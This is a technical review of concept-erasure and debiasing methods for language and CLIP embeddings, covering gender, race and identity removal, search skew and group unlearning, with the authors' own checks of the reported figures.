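A projection works less well when the attribute is encoded in a strongly nonlinear way. In a test on tweets with race labels inferred from dialect, LEACE followed by LEOPARD kept only 15 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict the race label with 57.2% accuracy. FaRM and KRaM lowered this to 53.7% and preserved more accuracy in predicting the tweets' sentiment.

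*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) replaces the single projection with a method, Obliviator, that alternates between two steps. In one step, it trains a neural network to reduce the statistical dependence between the embedding and the attribute while preserving dependence on the original embedding and, if available, on task labels. The measure of dependence covers a wide range of smooth functions, so it can detect differences in spread and shape. In the other step, it rewrites the embedding using functions that make the useful information easier to find, excluding any that correlate with the attribute. Repeating these steps gives a record of how much utility is lost with each gain in erasure.

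On biographies and two tasks with tweets, Obliviator reduced the best of several nonlinear classifiers to about chance accuracy in predicting the erased attribute. With BERT models adapted to each task, the best competing method left accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. The loss of task accuracy from erasure varied with the embeddings. When guided by profession labels, Obliviator erased gender from the embeddings of DeepSeek, a larger language model, with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between erasure and task accuracy partly reflects how a particular model mixes the attributes, and not only how they are related in the world.

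A later method supports this. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, trained one network to compress each embedding and another to reconstruct the original from the compressed version and the gender label. Because the second network receives gender separately, the compressed version does not need to contain it, and a penalty discourages the compressed version from depending on gender. The compressed version must keep everything else, or the reconstruction will fail.

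On BERT biographies, this method kept profession accuracy at about 74% with gender accuracy at about 56%. Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. A good part of the earlier loss in profession accuracy therefore came from the erasure methods and was not inherent to removing gender. These figures are not strictly comparable with those for LEOPARD because the papers trained their own classifiers.

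Simai and colleagues also proved that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together would remove the concept and preserve all other information. The proof assumes that the concept is statistically independent of everything else, but gender is associated with profession in the biographies and with age in CelebA. When they varied the dependence in a simulation, small departures from independence caused small losses. For real data, the evidence of erasure is still that the classifiers tried so far have failed to recover the concept.

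### Keeping the information a task needs

LEACE makes the smallest change overall, but that change may affect information needed for a task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which sets the covariance between the embedding and the unwanted concept to zero while leaving the embedding's covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. Among the linear methods that do both, SPLICE changes the embeddings least.

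In the earlier example, gender lies along (1, 0) and age along (0.6, 0.8). An orthogonal projection that removes gender turns an embedding $(a,b)$ into $(0,b)$, which shrinks the distance between young and old from 1 to 0.8. A projection that removes (1, 0) but preserves (0.6, 0.8) turns $(a,b)$ into $(0.75b,b)$, which keeps the distance at 1.

But both results contain only the number $b$, so the second projection recovers no information. It stretches the distance between young and old people, and the variation within each group, by the same factor. Holsteg and colleagues proved more generally that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions from either.

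The choice does matter for a classifier that nobody retrains. CLIP's prompts are such classifiers, so preserving covariance with age might keep age prompts working after gender is removed. Holsteg and colleagues did not test this. In their closest experiment, they altered the last layer of Llama language models without retraining. They measured how much a profession's stereotype and its factual gender (a waitress is a woman, for example) each affected the odds of "he" over "she". Values above 1 mean a higher score for maleness raised the odds of "he".

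| | Effect of stereotype | Effect of factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLICE retained more of the factual effect than LEACE in both models, but it raised the effect by half in Llama 2 7B and lowered it by almost a third in Llama 3 8B. Preserving a covariance therefore does not guarantee that a model's behaviour stays the same.

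Holsteg and colleagues also applied SPLICE to the raw pixels of CelebA photographs, without an image encoder. They removed smiling and preserved glasses in a sample where the two labels agreed 90% of the time. The altered photographs were often darker around the eyes of people with glasses and lighter around the eyes of people without them.

### Attributes that remain readable within each task class

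When the task and the unwanted attribute are correlated, erasing the attribute across the whole population can create a difference between the attribute's groups within each task class. Suppose 80% of women and 20% of men in a dataset are smiling, and a smile score is 1 for smiling people and 0 for everyone else. The score averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Lowering every woman's score by 0.3 and raising every man's by 0.3 makes both averages 0.5.

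| | Original score | After equalising the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling women | 1 | 0.7 |
| Smiling men | 1 | 1.3 |
| Other women | 0 | −0.3 |
| Other men | 0 | 0.3 |

Among smiling people, the score originally had no relation to gender, but now it predicts gender perfectly. It is also worse at detecting smiles, because the distance between smiling women and unsmiling men has fallen from 1 to 0.4.

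He and colleagues proved that this conflict is general for linear methods. Let $q$ be the share of images in task class 1. For class $w$, let $c_w$ be the covariance between embedding and attribute within the class, $\rho_w$ the share of its members with the attribute, and $m_w$ its average embedding. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(m_1-m_0)$$

LEACE makes the left side zero. If the attribute is more common in one class and the classes still have different averages, the last term on the right is nonzero. At least one of $c_0$ and $c_1$ must be nonzero to cancel it, so a linear classifier can still detect the attribute within the corresponding class.

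Among these tests of newer erasure methods, only those by He and colleagues use vision-language embeddings. They applied LEACE to CelebA embeddings from CLIP ViT-B/32, SigLIP and two encoders trained without text. They used 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the unwanted concept. They took the CLIP embeddings from just before the step that maps images into the space shared with text, so each had 768 numbers, and did not scale them to length one. The results therefore concern CLIP's image encoder but not the exact embeddings that CLIP compares with prompts.

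After LEACE was applied, classifiers were trained to recover the attribute and tested on people who appeared in none of the training data. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the attribute scores higher than one without it. Linear classifiers reached 0.538 to 0.554 on average, depending on the encoder, and small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. LEACE had therefore removed most of the linear information about the attribute but little of the nonlinear information.

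Within task classes, the best classifier for CLIP reached 0.900, and 96.3% of the original advantage over chance remained. Most of this remaining advantage comes from ordinary nonlinear information, not from the conflict in the equation. A linear classifier that was also given the task label reached only 0.579, or 0.619 for the most strongly correlated third of pairs.

The effect was easier to see in 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the unwanted attribute was a chest tube. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. With embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on X-rays alone, LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Yet among X-rays with the same diagnosis, the best classifier could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870. With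 BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model for medicine, a small neural network could still detect tubes after LEACE with an AUROC of 0.731 on the same test.

A common check, which tests the altered embeddings on their own, would have missed this. A classifier given only the altered RAD-DINO embeddings predicted the presence of a tube with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.886 from the diagnosis alone. An auditor might therefore conclude that the embeddings revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis.

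He and colleagues therefore modified LEACE to remove the covariance with the attribute within each task class and leave the part that follows from the task itself. Their version, TC-LEACE, deletes at most two directions and, once fitted, does not need an image's labels. On the RAD-DINO embeddings, the linear classifier for collapsed lungs recovered to 0.865, while detection of tubes within diagnosis classes stayed at about the same level (0.767). When they fitted and tested each method on the same X-rays, a linear classifier given the diagnosis detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two classes after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

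On CelebA, TC-LEACE helped only when the attributes were strongly correlated. In the most correlated third of attribute pairs, it removed about two thirds of the accuracy loss that LEACE caused between groups. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

Using each image's own label to equalise the averages can make the attribute easier to detect. In the smile example, the scores contained no information about gender until they were shifted up or down by 0.3 according to each person's gender. He and colleagues tested a published method of this kind on the X-ray embeddings. Within diagnosis classes, the method raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original embeddings.

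## Projection experiments on gender and identity

LEACE and its successors are designed to prevent new classifiers from predicting an attribute. Most projection experiments on CLIP have had the more modest goal of making a neutral search such as "a photo of a doctor" return women and men in more equal numbers. Changing the prompt's embedding can achieve this even if every photograph's embedding still encodes gender. Work on identity has used a harder test, which measures whether a trained verifier can still match photographs of the same person after the projection.

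### Gender directions from prompts

Prompts are a convenient source for a gender direction because they require no labeled photographs. In *CLIP-Lite*, Shrivastava, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) used them with a small CLIP-like model they trained on 118,000 captioned photographs. They wrote pairs of sentences such as "I am a boy" and "I am a girl", used PCA to find the directions in which the paired sentences differed most, and removed those directions from the image embeddings.

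The researchers then measured how well ten male and ten female sentences matched photographs of men and of women, using the ten best matches from each group. For the male sentences, the average similarity was 0.085 for men and 0.057 for women before the gender subspace was deleted from the image embeddings, and 0.069 and 0.067 afterward. This result was almost guaranteed, because the test sentences came from the set that defined the gender subspace, and an image embedding with no component along the difference between two sentences is equally similar to both. A newly trained classifier might still have detected gender in the altered embeddings.

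*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) rejects editing embeddings, citing Gonen and Goldberg's finding that "neutralised" words still showed gender bias in the distances between their word embeddings.

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, left the image embeddings alone and projected the text embeddings. If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the embeddings of prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", the projection is

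$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

This deletes the embeddings of both prompts, and so removes what the prompts have in common as well as the difference between them.

A few prompts may describe gender poorly, so Chuang and colleagues added a calibration step. It uses $n$ pairs of prompts that should become alike once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". If each column of a matrix $D$ is the difference between the two embeddings of one pair, the calibrated matrix is

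$$P^{*}=P_0\left(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\,DD^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The added factor shrinks an embedding along the directions in which the pairs differ, most strongly where they differ most. The user sets the strength $\lambda$. Neither step needs images or training.

Chuang and colleagues tested plain and calibrated projection on classifying hair as blond or dark in CelebA. With ViT-L/14, accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender was 72.8% before projection, 71.1% after plain projection and 76.1% after calibrated projection. Trager and colleagues' simpler method of averaging prompts reached 83.9%. For a CLIP model built on ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, Chuang and colleagues report that plain projection lowered worst-case accuracy from 75.9% to 61.4%. But all three of their figures for that case are identical to those for a different dataset and model,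 so one set may be a copying error.

### Searches that become more skewed

The usual measure for searches is MaxSkew@1000. It compares each group's share of the top 1,000 results with a target share and takes the largest log ratio:

$$\text{MaxSkew}=\max_g\,\ln\frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the results}}{\text{target share of group } g}$$

The skew is zero when every group has its target share. If the target is half women and half men, a skew of 0.206 means that one gender makes up about 61% of the results.

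In *FairerCLIP*, Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024) searched FairFace with ten prompts unrelated to facial features, such as "A photo of a friendly person". They compared the two projections with their FairerCLIP method, which trains functions that change both image and text embeddings. The training penalises any statistical dependence on the unwanted attribute, including nonlinear dependence.

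| | Sex, ViT-B/32 | Sex, ViT-L/14 | Race, ViT-B/32 | Race, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.768 |
| Plain projection | 0.146 | 0.349 | 0.755 | 0.605 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.102 | 0.200 | 0.638 | 0.461 |
| FairerCLIP | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.408 | 0.428 |

Plain projection reduced the skew by sex in ViT-B/32, where the larger group's share fell from about 61% to 58%, but increased it in ViT-L/14, where the share rose to about 71%. Calibration corrected most of the damage in ViT-L/14 but left the skew close to its original level.

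A projection can increase skew if the prompts and the images have different gender directions. Suppose that the average images of women and men differ by 0.2 on each of two coordinates, with women higher on both, while the "woman" and "man" prompts differ only on the first. A query with the values 0.3 and −0.3 on these coordinates favours neither group, because $0.2\times 0.3-0.2\times 0.3=0$. Setting its first coordinate to zero leaves only the part that favours men. The query is then equally similar to both prompts, but its average similarity to images of women is 0.06 lower than to images of men.

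More recent comparisons have found the same unreliability. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports gender skew on FairFace for ViT-B/16 with four kinds of prompts. The comparison includes Bend-VLM, which computes a separate correction for each query, and the paper's own method, DebiasLens. DebiasLens fits a sparse autoencoder to the embeddings, finds the concepts active for nearly all examples of one gender and not the other, and switches off the strongest.

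| | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.195 | 0.338 |
| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 | 0.520 |
| Bend-VLM | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.091 |
| DebiasLens on text | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.081 |

Projection improved results for adjectives and activities but worsened them for occupations. On the stereotype prompts, where correction matters most, it raised the larger group's share from about 70% to 84%. Bend-VLM's consistent results suggest that the best gender direction to remove depends on the query, although the methods also differ in other ways.

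The outcome also depends on which photographs are searched. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, applied the projection of Chuang and colleagues to ViT-B/16. The projection lowered gender skew on FairFace from 0.218 to 0.161 but raised it on UTKFace, another face dataset, from 0.114 to 0.179. When they used it to remove age, skew rose on both datasets. Removing gender also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, where the labels are mostly animals and objects, from 68.3% to 65.1%.

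Han and colleagues avoid this problem by correcting only the queries that seem related to a demographic attribute. For each of these queries, they adjust the text encoder in a few steps and then reset it. This lowered gender skew on UTKFace to 0.051 and raised ImageNet accuracy to 70.4%, but most of the gain in accuracy came from using a larger CLIP model as a guide. With a guide of the same size, accuracy was 68.7%. A corrected query takes about 467 milliseconds, compared with 4.5 for the original model.

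### How removing one bias amplifies another

Even a projection that succeeds for gender can increase a query's bias along other attributes. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, traced this to the division by length in cosine similarity. They define the bias of a query $v$ between two groups with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ as

$$\text{bias}(v,d_1,d_2)=\cos(v,d_1)-\cos(v,d_2)$$

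Let $P_Cv$ be the part of the query that lies in the deleted subspace. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are orthogonal to that subspace, the deletion does not change the query's dot product with either of them. But the query is now shorter, and the cosine divides by its length, so both cosines grow by the same factor:

$$\text{bias after}=\frac{\|v\|}{\|v-P_Cv\|}\times\text{bias before}$$

If the projection removes a share $s$ of a unit-length query's squared length, rescaling the result to length one multiplies the remaining coordinates by $1/\sqrt{1-s}$. For example, a unit-length query might be about (0.6, 0.2, 0.77), where the first coordinate is gender and the second is race. The two race groups point along (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so the query's race bias is $0.2-(-0.2)=0.4$. Deleting the first coordinate removes $0.6^2=36\%$ of the squared length and leaves a vector of length 0.8. Rescaling it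 to length one gives about (0, 0.25, 0.97) and raises the race bias to 0.5, or 1.25 times its original value.

The amplification therefore results from orthogonality, which is usually what makes a removal safe. The amplification is small when the query has little gender content. For example, a projection that removes 4% of the query's squared length multiplies the other biases by only 1.02.

This factor alone cannot change the order of search results, because it multiplies the query's similarity to every image equally. The order changes because gender no longer contributes to the scores, which gives everything else more influence. Suppose the gender part accounted for 36% of the variance in the scores and was uncorrelated with the rest. If the average scores of two race groups were 0.5 standard deviations apart before the projection, they would be 0.625 apart after it. This is also an increase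 by a factor of 1.25, but here the 36% is a share of the variance in scores, not of the query's length.

If the two concepts are not orthogonal, the formula gains a second term, which can raise or lower the bias. Gerych and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.0256 between gender and race directions, an angle of about 88.5 degrees. Two random directions in 512 dimensions would be no closer to perpendicular. The figure probably describes their prompt-based directions, which they computed by subtracting neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person". The average image embeddings of women and of white people share CLIP's large common vector, so without a similar subtraction their cosine would be close to 1.

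### Rotating instead of deleting

To avoid the amplification, Gerych and colleagues replace the deleted part of the query with something neutral of the same length. They call the method WRING:

$$v_{\text{WRING}}=v-P_Cv+\|P_Cv\|\,w$$

The vector $w$ has length one, lies in the gender subspace, and is equally similar to every group direction. If the columns of $A$ are the group directions, all of the same length, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then

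$$w=\frac{\tilde w}{\|\tilde w\|},\qquad \tilde w=A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

Suppose the directions for women and men are $m+a$ and $m-a$, with $m$ and $a$ orthogonal. Then $w$ points along $m$, the part they share. The method turns the query's gender component towards $m$ without changing the query's length or its bias along any concept orthogonal to the gender subspace. The formula requires linearly independent group directions, so it fails if the midpoint $m$ is subtracted first, because only $a$ and $-a$ remain.

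Gerych and colleagues tested gender and race on FairFace and CelebA, dog breed and background on Spawrious (a collection of dog pictures), and season, colour and gender on photographs of fashion products. In each test they removed one concept and measured the skew of that concept and another. Skew here means the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the whole dataset. They took the group directions from prompts or from average image embeddings.

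| | ViT-L/14, removed concept | ViT-L/14, change in other concept | ViT-B/32, removed concept | ViT-B/32, change in other concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.167 | – | 0.135 | – |
| Projection, from prompts | 0.150 | −0.6% | 0.161 | −0.3% |
| Projection, from images | 0.048 | +26.7% | 0.047 | +20.8% |
| Rotation, from prompts | 0.152 | −0.8% | 0.158 | +1.0% |
| Rotation, from images | 0.048 | +0.4% | 0.045 | −1.5% |

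Directions from text prompts are convenient to obtain, but they barely reduced the skew in ViT-L/14 and increased it in ViT-B/32, with both projection and rotation. This fits other evidence that a concept's text direction can be a poor estimate of its image direction.

When the directions came from images, both methods removed about two thirds of the skew, but only projection had a large average effect on the other concept. That effect varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 percentage points, so projection's side effects are hard to predict. In a third model, trained on a public collection of two billion image-text pairs, the average increase was only 5.3% for projection, compared with 1.6% for rotation. Gerych and colleagues also give separate results for 54 combinations of dataset, model, query type and concept, excluding the fashion photographs. Rotation changed the other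 concept less than projection did in 51 of them. The largest side effects occurred on CelebA when projection removed race and the test measured gender. CelebA has no race labels, so CLIP's own zero-shot classification supplied them.

The fashion photographs are a harder case because the average cosine between their concepts was as high as 0.23. Gerych and colleagues conclude that rotation maintained retrieval accuracy on these photographs, but their figures are mixed. In the model trained on two billion pairs, using image directions to rotate colour away lowered accuracy for tops from 81% to 63%. In ViT-B/32, using prompts to rotate season away lowered it from 44% to 14%.

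Rotation's advantage over projection also shrank in classification. In classifying hair colour on CelebA, removing gender raised the accuracy of the worst gender group from 72.8% to 78.9% with projection and 80.6% with rotation, while FairerCLIP reached 84.8%. But the gap between average and worst-group accuracy by skin tone widened from 5.3 percentage points in the original model to 6.4 with projection and 8.9 with rotation.

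Like the projection of prompts, rotating the query leaves gender readable in the photographs' own embeddings.

### Deleting the directions that distinguish people

For identity, George and colleagues altered the image embeddings themselves. They made two balanced collections from CelebA and VGGFace2, each with 20 photographs per person. In each, they used 320 people for training, 80 for setting thresholds and 80 for testing. No person appears in more than one group, so a verifier can succeed only if what it learned also distinguishes people outside the training group.

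The verifier is a matrix $W$, fitted by regularised least squares to pairs of photographs of the training people. It maps each embedding $z$ to $zW$ and accepts a pair as the same person if the cosine similarity between the two results exceeds a threshold. George and colleagues set the threshold aiming for a false-accept rate (the share of pairs of different people that are accepted) of 1 in 10,000, then counted how many pairs of photographs of the same person passed. A strict threshold makes sense because a search through millions of faces makes so many comparisons that even a low error rate would produce many false matches.

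To find the identity subspace, they averaged the embeddings of each training person, subtracted the overall average, and arranged the results as the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives orthogonal directions in order of how much the people's averages vary along them. If the columns of $U_r$ are the first $r$ of these directions, the new embedding is

$$\tilde z=\frac{Pz}{\|Pz\|},\qquad P=I-U_rU_r^{\top}$$

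For CLIP ViT-B/32 they chose $r=192$, so the projection deletes 192 of the 512 dimensions. They also fitted a projection to one collection and applied it to the photographs of the other. The table shows the percentage of same-person pairs that the verifier accepted with CLIP, by the number of photographs of each training person it had learned from.

| | Original | Projection from same collection | Projection from other collection |
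|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 1 photograph | 16.4 | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| CelebA, 4 photographs | 19.7 | 15.4 | 10.6 |
| CelebA, 16 photographs | 19.8 | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| VGGFace2, 1 photograph | 3.5 | 0.1 | 13.0 |
| VGGFace2, 4 photographs | 10.0 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| VGGFace2, 16 photographs | 14.1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

For comparison, the verifier accepted about 94% of same-person pairs on CelebA when it used ArcFace, a model trained for face recognition. CLIP is much weaker at matching photos of the same person, and the projection weakened it further in most cases.

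### How close to chance

George and colleagues conclude that the projection reduces a linear verifier's access to identity to "near-chance". A verifier that guessed would accept same-person pairs at the same rate as different-person pairs, 0.01%. The 13.0% on CelebA is 1,300 times that rate, and the 2.3% on VGGFace2 is 230 times. The claim is closest to true for VGGFace2 with one photograph per training person, where the rate was 0.1%. It is wrong for CelebA, where about two thirds of the original matches were still accepted. CLIP also missed George and colleagues' example privacy target on CelebA, which was acceptance of no more than 5%.

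The false-accept rate on CelebA is uncertain because the test includes only about 6,400 pairs of different people. A single false match gives a rate of 1 in 6,400, so the test cannot confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000. The claim would still fail even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, because acceptance of 13.0% would be 130 times chance.

Other results suggest that all these percentages are noisy. When George and colleagues varied the number of deleted directions, they used the same collections and 16 photographs per training person, but CLIP's original rate on CelebA was 7.3% instead of 19.8%. With 192 directions deleted, it was 3.5% instead of 13.0%. They do not explain the difference, and they describe the two experiments in nearly the same way, except that one averages over three random splits and the other over five. The rise from 3.5% to 13.0% on VGGFace2, with the projection fitted to CelebA,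 may also be partly due to an unstable threshold. It is still a reason to be cautious about George and colleagues' suggestion to fit one projection and use it everywhere.

All four researchers work for Persona, which sells identity verification. According to their paper, privacy law keeps many firms from using face recognition, and these firms want image-matching tools that do not count as biometric. Persona would benefit commercially from a finding that a simple projection removes nearly all identity information from CLIP embeddings. However, the researchers published the full tables, so readers can check the claim.

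### Whether 192 dimensions is compact

George and colleagues also describe identity as occupying a compact subspace that is the same across datasets, but the projection removes 192 directions, or 37.5% of CLIP's dimensions. The average embeddings of 320 people can differ along at most 319 directions, so the projection removes 60% of these. It still leaves differences between the averages of the people in the training set, whereas linear guardedness would require those averages to be equal.

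On CelebA, the 64 directions along which people's averages varied most accounted for very little of the verifier's success. Deleting them lowered acceptance from 7.3% to 6.6%. If identity were compact, this should have removed most of it. Acceptance fell to 5.7% after deleting 128 directions and to 3.5% after 192. The evidence that identity is compact is stronger on VGGFace2, where acceptance fell from 7.1% to 4.7% after deleting the first 64 directions and to 2.3% after deleting all 192.

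To test whether the subspace is the same across datasets, George and colleagues compare the one fitted to CelebA with the one fitted to VGGFace2. They report only the cosine of the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, which was 0.9998 for CLIP. This doesn't show that the subspaces match as a whole. Two random 192-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space would have a closest pair with a cosine of about 0.97, and a single common direction, such as gender, would be enough to raise this to almost 1. The cosines of the other 191 pairs would be much more informative. The cross-dataset acceptance rates are better evidence of overlap, since the projection fitted to VGGFace2 worked at least as well on CelebA as the one fitted to CelebA.

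The projection also seems to delete some information about surroundings. In a separate test, George and colleagues blurred the face in a portrait and compared the result with two other images, one of the same person in different surroundings and one with another person's face in the same surroundings. As the blur increased, the original encoders switched from rating the image of the same person as more similar to rating the one with the same surroundings as more similar. This switch was much weaker after the projection. Averages of 20 photographs per person could plausibly contain information about surroundings, since several of the photographs may come from the same event.

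### Other attacks, and the cost to other tasks

George and colleagues also trained a nonlinear verifier, a small neural network with two hidden layers. On CelebA with 16 photographs per training person, it accepted 26.9% of same-person pairs with the original CLIP embeddings and 0.5% after the projection. The drop is not strong evidence of erasure, because the simpler linear verifier still accepted 13.0% of same-person pairs after the projection. A network of this kind can approximate any linear map, so its lower rate probably reflects how it was trained, and the linear result is the better estimate of how much an attacker could recover.

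They also tried to reconstruct faces from embeddings with four existing methods and used face-recognition models to check whether the results matched the original person. With face-recognition embeddings, 67% to 100% of reconstructions matched. With CLIP's original embeddings, one method almost never produced a match, and the other three did so 5% to 7% of the time. After the projection, two of these three rates barely changed, and the third fell from 7% to 2% on 100 faces. Because reconstruction rarely worked even before the projection, these results are weak evidence about the projection's effect. They show that matching two photographs of a person with CLIP is much easier than reconstructing the face.

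The projection appeared to do little harm to other tasks. George and colleagues fitted it to VGGFace2 and applied it to ImageNet. A classifier that labels each picture by its nearest neighbours kept 98.3% of its original accuracy, and a linear probe reached 100.7% of its original accuracy. With LEACE in place of their projection, the probe reached 105.6%. Deleting directions cannot add information, so a gain of that size suggests that the original probe could have been trained better, and differences of a few per cent in this test mean little.

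ImageNet is also an easy test for a projection fitted to faces, because few of its thousand labels involve the attributes most at risk. These are the attributes that vary from person to person, such as gender, age, skin tone and hair colour, because each contributes to the differences between people's average embeddings. A system that must forget who someone is but still recognise that the person is old or has dark hair depends on these attributes.

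## An experiment on removing one demographic group

Haruna and colleagues made CLIP forget young women and measured how its labels for young men, older women and older men changed. They conclude that the forgotten group's predictions move to the most similar remaining group, an effect they call bias redistribution. Their measurements are useful, but several of their conclusions conflict with their figures.

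### Four groups and three methods

The experiment used the 19,962 photographs in CelebA's test set. The labels "Young" and "Male" divide them into 10,331 young women, 4,783 young men, 1,916 older women and 2,932 older men. Three CLIP models (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) matched each photograph with one of four prompts, such as "a photo of a young woman" or "a photo of an old man". Haruna and colleagues chose young women as the forget set because they were the largest group and the one that all three models labelled most accurately.

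Let $w_f$ be the embedding of the "young woman" prompt and $w_k$ the embedding of another group's prompt. The simplest method, prompt erasure, sets $w_f$ to zero.

Prompt reweighting also ends by setting $w_f$ to zero, but first adds a share of it to each of the other prompts:

$$w_k\leftarrow\frac{w_k+a_k w_f}{\|w_k+a_k w_f\|},\qquad a_k=\frac{e^{\cos(w_f,w_k)/0.07}}{\sum_{j\neq f}e^{\cos(w_f,w_j)/0.07}}$$

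The shares $a_k$ add up to 1, and the prompts most similar to "young woman" get the largest shares. A prompt whose cosine similarity is 0.05 higher than another's gets about twice as large a share.

The last method, which Haruna and colleagues call Refusal Vector, is a mean-difference projection. Let $\mu_f$ be the average image embedding of young women and $\mu_r$ that of everyone else, and let $v$ be the direction of $\mu_f-\mu_r$. The method removes the component along $v$ from every image embedding and rescales the result to length one. It applies the same projection to the prompt embeddings.

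Forget accuracy is the percentage of young women whom the model still labels correctly. Retained accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the other three groups. The parity gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among all four groups. The redistribution score is the average size of the change in accuracy for the retained groups, ignoring its sign:

$$\text{RS}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k\neq f}|\Delta\text{Acc}_k|$$

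The results for ViT-B/32 were as follows.

| | Forget accuracy (%) | Retained accuracy (%) | Parity gap | Redistribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 98.76 | 54.54 | 0.730 | – |
| Prompt erasure | 0 | 78.57 | 0.970 | 24.03 |
| Prompt reweighting | 0 | 82.75 | 0.958 | 37.62 |
| Projection | 64.30 | 33.14 | 0.534 | 21.47 |

Prompt erasure raised accuracy by 71.19 percentage points on older women, but by only 0.88 on young men and 0.03 on older men. Accuracy on older women rose by 61.12 points in ViT-L/14 and 65.81 points in ViT-B/16.

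Haruna and colleagues explain this by the cosine similarities between the groups' average image embeddings in ViT-B/32. The similarity was 0.945 between young and older women and 0.935 between young and older men, but only 0.885 between young women and young men and 0.878 between older women and older men. They infer that the embeddings differ more by gender than by age, and that this is why predictions move from young women to older women. They also report a cosine similarity of 0.929 between $\mu_f$ and $\mu_r$, and argue that perfect erasure is impossible when the averages are so nearly parallel.

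### What the original model called older women

The 71-point rise is in accuracy on photographs of older women only, so it is an improvement for that group. Apart from one example face whose label changed to "old woman", the paper does not report which labels young women received after the erasure.

It also does not report how the original model labelled the older women, but this follows from how prompt erasure works. Erasing one prompt leaves an image's similarity to the other three unchanged. As long as those similarities are positive, only images previously labelled "young woman" can get a new label. The original model must therefore have labelled at least 71% of the older women as young.

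The paper does not list the accuracies for the retained groups either, but its other figures determine them. Young women had the highest accuracy in the original model, 98.76%, and the parity gap was 72.98 points, so the lowest group was at 25.78%. Adding 71.19 gives 96.97%, which is exactly the parity gap after prompt erasure, when young women were at zero. The lowest group was therefore older women. The retained accuracy then gives the sum of the two figures for men, and the parity gap after the projection shows how to divide it. The only split that keeps every accuracy below 100% gives these results:

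| Accuracy (%) | Young women | Young men | Older women | Older men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 98.8 | 92.4 | 25.8 | 45.4 |
| Prompt erasure | 0 | 93.3 | 97.0 | 45.4 |
| Prompt reweighting | 0 | 78.3 | 95.8 | 74.2 |
| Projection | 64.3 | 62.6 | 25.9 | 11.0 |

The original model labelled young people of both genders well and older people of both genders badly, which suggests that its prompts put the boundary between young and old in the wrong place. CelebA's "not young" group probably includes many middle-aged people, and a prompt like "an old woman" doesn't describe a 45-year-old woman well.

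CelebA's age labels are also less reliable than its gender labels. The two people who relabelled 1,000 images for Wu and colleagues disagreed on "Young" for 169 images and on "Male" for 23. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, the "Young" label differed in 190 pairs and the "Male" label in 12.

After prompt erasure, "old woman" was the only prompt left for women, so the model could label older women correctly without using age. It probably gave most young women the same label. If it did so for all 10,331, at most about 15% of the photographs labelled "old woman" would show older women. That would be a serious failure, but it would not affect accuracy on the retained groups.

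Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, deliberately produced a similar effect by subtracting a constant from the score of one class in an image classifier, without changing its internal features. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy on the suppressed class fell from 93.20% to 0%. Accuracy on the other classes rose from 95.53% to 96.14%, because the model no longer misclassified their images as the suppressed class. In CLIP, retained accuracy rose far more, by 24 points, because the original model had applied the "young woman" label so often.

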